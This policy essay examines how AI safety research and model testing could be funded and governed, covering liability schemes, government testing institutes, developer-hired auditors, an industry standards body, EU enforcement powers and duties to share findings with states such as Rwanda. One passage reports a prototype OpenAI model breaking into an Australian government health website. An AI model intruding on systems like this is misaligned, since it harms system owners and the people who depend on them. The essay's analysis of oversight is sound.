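Vermont's Climate Superfund Act requires companies that were responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about 20 years to pay a share of what climate change costs the state. Vermont plans to spend the money on repairing damage and preparing for more. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests doing the same for AI. If AI made cyberattacks more common, for example, developers would pay part of the public cost of recovering from them.

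This applies the polluter-pays principle after the damage is done. The bill is hard to calculate. Suppose a state spends $100 million recovering from cyberattacks, investigators attribute 30% of the damage to AI, and one developer's models account for half of that. The developer would owe 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $15 million, and it would dispute both percentages. Frazier thinks dividing responsibility may be easier than it sounds because a few companies make the most widely used models, though he accepts that it is a big assumption that attacks can be traced to AI. He also expects companies to argue that such laws punish them for conduct that was legal at the time.

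Recovery funds are a poor source of money for research because they start paying only after harm has occurred, and perhaps only after years in court. They could still help fund preparation for the next attack, such as research on restoring a hospital's computers faster.

### Shared liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on the risk it poses, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states have a similar system for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help pay the claims against one that fails.

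This would change the calculation in the earlier example, in which a developer worth $5 billion skips a $20 million programme that would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of $50 billion in damage. If four larger competitors had to split the $45 billion it can't pay equally, each would owe $11.25 billion after a disaster, an expected loss of $11.25 million. If they split the cost of the programme instead, each would pay $5 million and come out $6.25 million ahead.

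More likely, they would press the careless developer to pay. Friedman expects companies to agree on common safety practices, hire outside auditors and share tools that make models safer. They might also set up a jointly owned insurance company, as many large American law firms have done, and offer better cover to members with better safety practices. But free-riding remains a problem. In the example, no competitor would pay for the whole programme alone, because it would spend $20 million to save $11.25 million.

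Developers might also take more risks if they knew that others would help pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others pay only after the company at fault has used up everything it has. He worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he also considers having the others pay sooner, with the company treating their payments as loans. He adds that the public already pays when developers are careless. Competitors are much better placed than the public to notice the carelessness and do something about it.

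Shared liability would still leave large gaps. AI companies might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, even together. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, about eight times Anthropic's expected value, and an AI catastrophe would probably make every AI company's shares fall at once. Victims would also have to win in court before anyone else owed them anything. Developers would mainly study dangers that could lead to enormous damages. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice in Kinyarwanda would never trigger the scheme, however many patients it harmed.

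### Joint research by competitors

Companies that might have to pay for one another's disasters would want to look at one another's models. Even without shared liability, they could save money by building tests together or pooling computing power for safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models already public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, runs a fund for independent research and has an agreement on sharing information.

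*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines why American competition law might discourage joint safety work. Courts automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks joint testing and incident sharing would probably be allowed, but companies can't be sure. The government, competitors and customers can all sue, and a company that loses may have to pay three times the damage.

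A 1993 law gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of research it covers, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages, so they would owe $10 million for a $10 million loss instead of $30 million. The law probably covers the joint design of safety tests. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so a promise by several developers to stop training whenever one finds a dangerous ability could still be illegal.

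Official guidance became less clear in December 2024, when the US government withdrew its 2000 guidelines on how it would judge cooperation between competitors. Under those guidelines, the government presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could replace it, which wouldn't have helped much in an industry with so few frontier developers. Felstead suggests new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research, or an exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for companies that warn one another about cyberattacks. Meanwhile, developers can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

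An antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangers seems worthwhile, provided that it doesn't extend to prices, customers or release dates. A joint research fund would need less protection than a joint pause, because companies can fund a study without agreeing to sell less.

Joint research also raises concerns beyond competition law. The participating companies would choose the topics, and they are unlikely to look hard for evidence that a method they all rely on doesn't work. They might also withhold the results from smaller competitors. Joint research is still a good way to build tools that every member needs, but somebody else should pay for research that might show that all the members are wrong.

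### Matching the payment to the reason

One way to choose between these methods is to consider what would happen next year if the payer no longer wanted to pay. If it owes the money as a matter of justice, it should still have to pay, which points to a levy, a compulsory charge or shared liability. If the reason is mutual benefit, contributors need a return they would lose by leaving, such as early warnings or access to a shared facility. If the money is a gift, the donor may stop, so researchers should get as much of it as possible in advance.

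If a company or donor would lose money from a particular finding, someone else should decide whether to look for it, even when that company or donor should pay the full cost of the research.

One fund may need several kinds of payment. In the earlier example of a $100 million fund, a levy on frontier developers would suit work on detecting dangerous abilities, because those developers create the danger. Richer states could make fixed yearly contributions, with a long notice period, to train evaluators in poor countries. Members could pay for the test library by subscription, and those that stopped paying would lose access.

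Compulsory payments need laws, which may take a long time. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax through its budget process with a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes out of 100. But the president can veto either kind of bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an override would be hard for strong AI legislation, although four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

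Until such laws exist, a voluntary fund is the most practical substitute for a levy. Contributors could pledge in writing to pay for several years, so that a second round of grants doesn't depend on a new appeal. Governments could also promise to subtract those payments from any later levy. Otherwise, a developer that expects a levy has a reason to save its money until the law takes effect.

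## Dividing the testing of AI models between developers and governments

A developer can pay for a test that somebody else runs, and a government can run a test that a company wrote. It therefore makes sense to decide separately who writes, pays for and runs tests.

| Part | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Independent experts, with the developer's advice | A developer could pick questions its model already handles well |
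| Giving access to the model | The developer | Nobody else can, unless the model is free to download |
| Running the test | The developer first, then an outsider | The developer can start earliest, but gains from a pass |
| Paying | The developer | Nobody would need the test without its product |
| Publishing the results | The outside tester | The developer has a reason to leave out bad news |
| Acting on them | The developer repairs faults; a government can stop a release | Only the developer can change the model, and it may prefer not to |

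Some tests need experts whom companies can't easily hire. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it does many kinds of testing itself but needs governments for national security risks, because they have expertise that nobody else has. Governments sometimes need companies too. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first from Scale's partnership with the American testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so officials should have someone else check the questions before using them on Meta's models.

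What testers can learn also depends on the kind of access they have. With only the public version of a model, they can check whether its safeguards work, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. Developers therefore often give the American centre versions with weaker safeguards or none. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access of the same kind as its employees have, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

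According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and two companies in a hurry could agree to test each other's models leniently. Their tests would be useful alongside an independent tester's work but a poor replacement for it.

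The most disputed part is the power to stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in November 2026 that the US government should have it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. A $5 million test is 0.05% of sales for a developer that sells $10 billion a year, but half of sales for one that sells $10 million. This difference is a strong objection to testing every small custom model, but a weak one to testing only the most capable models, whoever makes them.

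### Government institutes that test by agreement

On 5 May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

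Microsoft also reached an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint research on how to evaluate dangerous abilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations.

None of these announcements mentions a fee. Taxpayers pay the testers and developers provide the models, so a company with billions in revenue has experts test its product at little expense to itself.

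The American public learns little in return. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. Britain's institute, UK AISI, is more open about its methods. In June 2026 it released parts of its evaluation software and a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

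A separate American scheme covers AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. President Trump created it in June 2026 through the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use a classified process to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to selected partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but still hadn't published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't tell what a review involved.

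Developers can refuse to take part in any of this. Mondaq suggests that the order may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That is plausible for an American company with government customers, but much less so for Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

Government testing institutes take no money from the companies they test, which helps their independence, but they depend on the companies' goodwill for access and so have a reason not to embarrass them. They also answer to politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the American centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties will bring it more money. A legal duty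 to publish a summary of every evaluation would make it harder for the companies or the White House to hide a bad result.

### Auditors whom the developers hire

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business, which is now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the accord is voluntary. Each company is supposed to have four layers of protection:

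- technical controls on its models
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor that checks them again
- a committee of independent board members that receives both sets of findings

The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's first review by then. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish.

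This arrangement costs taxpayers almost nothing, because each company hires its own auditor. That is also its main weakness. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If a developer with weak controls has a 30% chance of satisfying any one auditor, and can quietly try three, its chance of finding one who approves is

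1 − 0.7³ = 0.657,

or about 66%. Even an honest auditor knows that a harsh report may cost it next year's contract. Developers could keep paying if someone else chose the auditor and the contract ran for several years whatever the auditor found.

Auditing also misses some problems that testing could find. The accord's auditors are supposed to check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work. They could do that well and still not find out whether the model gives, for example, dangerous medical advice in Kinyarwanda.

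Signing Trump's "super intelligence" accord is voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and leaders of AMD and Palantir attended the signing event but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that its measures might later become law. Some American states have acted sooner. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

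Rwanda gets no rights under the accord. The auditor reports to the company's board, so a hospital in Kigali will learn of the auditor's findings only if the company publishes them.

### A standards body that the developers run

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they don't appear to have announced a launch.

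*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the planned work of the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. The organization would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require, and approve auditors. Its founders haven't decided whether it should test models itself. Some members of the working group think the American centre has too few resources to do the testing, but they haven't settled how the centre and the organization would divide it.

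*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by its members' fees. It has power because American law requires most brokers to belong to it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The AI companies' plan so far has neither compulsory membership nor government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without legal backing, the new body could expel a developer that breaks its rules but couldn't stop that developer from releasing a model.

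Another difficulty is membership, because Meta and many developers of downloadable models are not expected to join the first round of evaluations. The body's standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Smaller developers worry that the three founders will write rules that keep competitors out. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the leading companies' safety concerns are sincere. But he points out that these companies also face cheaper rivals and have a commercial interest in the rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

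Competition law may limit what the founders can do together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a narrower bill would protect companies that share information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The bill would help companies warn each other, but not necessarily set a common standard for when to hold back a model.

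The body could still be useful by approving auditors and assigning them to companies, which the accord doesn't do. Developers could then no longer pick a lenient auditor. The arrangement would be credible only if people from outside the industry controlled the assignments.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

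The Commission can ask a developer for documents first. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, and even to its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The largest fine is

the greater of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million.

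The Commission could therefore fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. It could fine one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of turnover, though it must keep fines proportionate.

Anthropic's Mythos model, launched in April 2026, shows why these powers matter. It soon caused concern in Brussels, and the Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The Commission still had to negotiate then, but two months later it could have backed a request with the threat of a fine, at least for a model on sale in the EU. A model that a developer uses only internally, or keeps out of Europe, is harder for the Commission to reach.

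Under this law, the developer pays for its own tests, while taxpayers pay for the Commission's evaluations. Outsiders may see little of the results, because the law requires officials to protect trade secrets.

Other governments can copy the approach if companies want to sell to customers in their countries. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet said when the law would start or which models it would cover. African governments could set the same condition if they bargained as a group.

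Here is how the four arrangements compare.

| Arrangement | Independence from developers | Cost to taxpayers | What outside states get | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, by agreement | Fair: no company money, but they need companies' consent | The testers' whole budget | What the institutes publish or pass on | Yes, at some political cost |
| Auditors under the accord | Weak: the developer chooses and pays | Almost none | Nothing by right | Yes |
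| The companies' own body | Weak, unless outsiders control it | Almost none | Common standards, if it publishes them | Yes |
| EU law | Strong | The Commission's staff and experts | Safer models, where developers repair them for everyone | Only by staying out of the EU market |

The EU's arrangement is the most independent and the hardest for developers to refuse, but its powers won't protect anyone until officials have the skill to use them. The American centre has fewer powers but has completed dozens of evaluations. A sensible combination would give an experienced institute a legal right of access to models and make developers pay for its work.

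### Paying a public tester with industry fees

American drug regulation shows how companies can pay a public examiner without choosing it. Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees that the agency uses to hire reviewers and meet agreed deadlines. In the 2026 fiscal year the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on reviewing human drugs.

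The drug company runs and pays for its own trials, and the agency examines the results. The company owes the agency's fee whether or not the drug is approved, and it can't take a rejected application to a more lenient American regulator. These rules avoid two of the main problems with letting a developer hire its own auditor.

Critics of the fees worry about capture, meaning that the agency might come to treat companies as its customers. The evidence is mixed. Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, compared drugs approved before and after the act. Reviews had become much faster, but the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had not changed significantly. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons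 than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later analysis.

So there is better evidence for worrying about deadlines than about the fees themselves. The two are connected, though, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its review-time targets with the industry before each renewal. Companies therefore help decide how long examiners have to review their products.

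A public AI tester with a budget of $80 million, about the size of the British institute's, could examine 20 frontier models a year for a fee of $4 million each. A frontier developer could easily afford that. The fee should be set by a formula in law and not depend on the result. Charging developers by their sales would be better than charging by the model, because a tester funded by per-model fees would lose money whenever it advised a company to cancel a model.

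The tester also needs the power to delay a release. Under the American order, the government has a model for at most 30 days. If it finds something alarming on the 29th day, it has no power under the order to make the developer wait. The FDA's power to refuse approval is therefore more important for an AI law to copy than its fees and deadlines.

### What the international network shares

Several governments with AI institutes formed a network in 2024 to work together on testing. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, the EU and Kenya, the only one from Africa. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

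The network's best-known work is a series of joint exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare their results. In one exercise in early 2025, members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated thousands of prompts and had people check an AI system's scores for the answers. Safeguards worked less well in some languages than in others, and the automatic scores were sometimes unreliable. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity weaknesses. These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to certify any model as safe.

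The exercises are useful to states outside the network. For example, Kiswahili is one of Rwanda's official languages, so Rwandan evaluators could start from the Kiswahili prompts. But the exercises don't give Rwanda access to models before release.

The network doesn't appear to charge a membership fee or pool money for testing. Each institute pays for its own staff and computing power, so a country needs to be able to afford an institute to do much in the network. In effect, taxpayers in the richer member states pay for methods that others may copy.

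Countries share their more sensitive information through bilateral agreements. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on new AI abilities and work together on testing methods, as Entrepreneur UK's *UK–Australia Pact on Fast-Moving AI Security Risks* (2026) reports. The British government's announcement, DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), describes UK AISI as sharing best practice with research bodies in "the world's major economies", a group that does not include Rwanda.

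African countries have started to build their own capacity to test AI. In October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa opened a centre that plans a laboratory for testing AI systems in African languages and conditions, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, wants Africa to rely less on foreign institutions to evaluate AI. The network could help cheaply by including such centres in its next joint exercise and paying for their computing time.

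### Whether a state owes its findings to others

The British institute might test an American model before its release and find that certain ordinary questions cause it to produce false drug doses. If a hospital in Kigali plans to use the model, does Britain have a duty to tell Rwanda about the finding?

As a matter of **justice**, Rwanda's main claim is against the developer, and Britain doesn't owe something to everyone who could use a test result just because it paid for the test. But if Britain has promised the developer to keep the finding secret, and the developer then releases the model without repairing it, Britain has helped to hide a danger to patients that both parties knew about, so it shares the blame for the harm.

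British officials could reply that without a promise of secrecy, the developer would never have handed over the model and nobody would have found the fault. That justifies keeping the model's inner workings confidential and giving the developer time to make repairs, but not staying silent while hospitals use a model that Britain knows to be dangerous. A tester should refuse to sign an agreement that has no exception for such cases.

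Beneficence supports a duty to warn even if Britain has promised nothing, because passing on a finding that the institute already has looks like an easy rescue. But a warning might jeopardize future testing. Suppose it would prevent $2 million worth of harm in Rwanda, but there is a 10% chance that the developer would respond by ending the institute's access, which prevents $100 million worth of harm. The expected loss of $10 million exceeds the $2 million benefit, so the rescue is no longer easy.

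The risk of losing access to a model after warning others about it depends on the arrangement for testing. A developer can punish the British institute by withdrawing from a voluntary agreement, but it can't lawfully avoid the European Commission's powers while it sells the model in the EU. A legal right of access therefore reduces the risk and removes an excuse for staying silent. Until Britain has such a right, the institute can reduce the risk by telling developers in advance which findings it will pass on, since a company that accepts those terms has little reason to feel betrayed later.

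Britain has a reason to share with partners that offer something in return, which explains its agreements with Australia and the United States. Rwanda's hospital reports and language tests might justify a similar, smaller exchange. Britain also benefits if its warning stops criminals from taking over poorly protected computers abroad and using them to attack British targets.

All three grounds support sharing some of what a tester knows, but not publishing everything. There are three main reasons to withhold some of it.

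Governments have good reason to keep the details of weapons tests secret, but they rarely have good reason to hide the fact that a model failed. Officials can tell other governments to keep a model away from certain systems without revealing how they tested it.

**Commercial confidentiality** protects a company's investment. The American order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and limit disclosure, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026). A developer can fairly object if a tester reveals how the developer trained a model, but not merely because customers will stop buying a product once they hear it is unsafe.

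Security is the hardest reason to weigh, because the same information can help both a hospital and an attacker. Timing also matters. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. That works less well for a model that people can download, because its users need the warning sooner, while the method of attack may have to stay secret for much longer.

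A tester could divide its findings as follows.

| What it knows | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| That a model in use is dangerous for a particular purpose | Every government and known user affected | At once |
| Which tests the model passed and failed | Everyone | At release, or after a short time for repairs |
| How to run the test | Any institute that can keep it safe | On request |
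| How to defeat the safeguards | The developer, and a few institutes that must check the repair | At once, in confidence |
| How the developer built the model | Nobody outside the agreement | Never, unless it is needed to explain a danger |

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health website. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff check once a day. If one of the richest AI companies can handle a warning to a close American ally this badly, a small African country shouldn't assume that it will hear in time.

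Fixing this would cost little. Every state, including those that will never test a model, could name an office that receives AI warnings at any hour, and the network could keep the list. Britain and the United States could then commit in their next testing agreements to warn those offices whenever a developer releases a model with a serious unrepaired fault.
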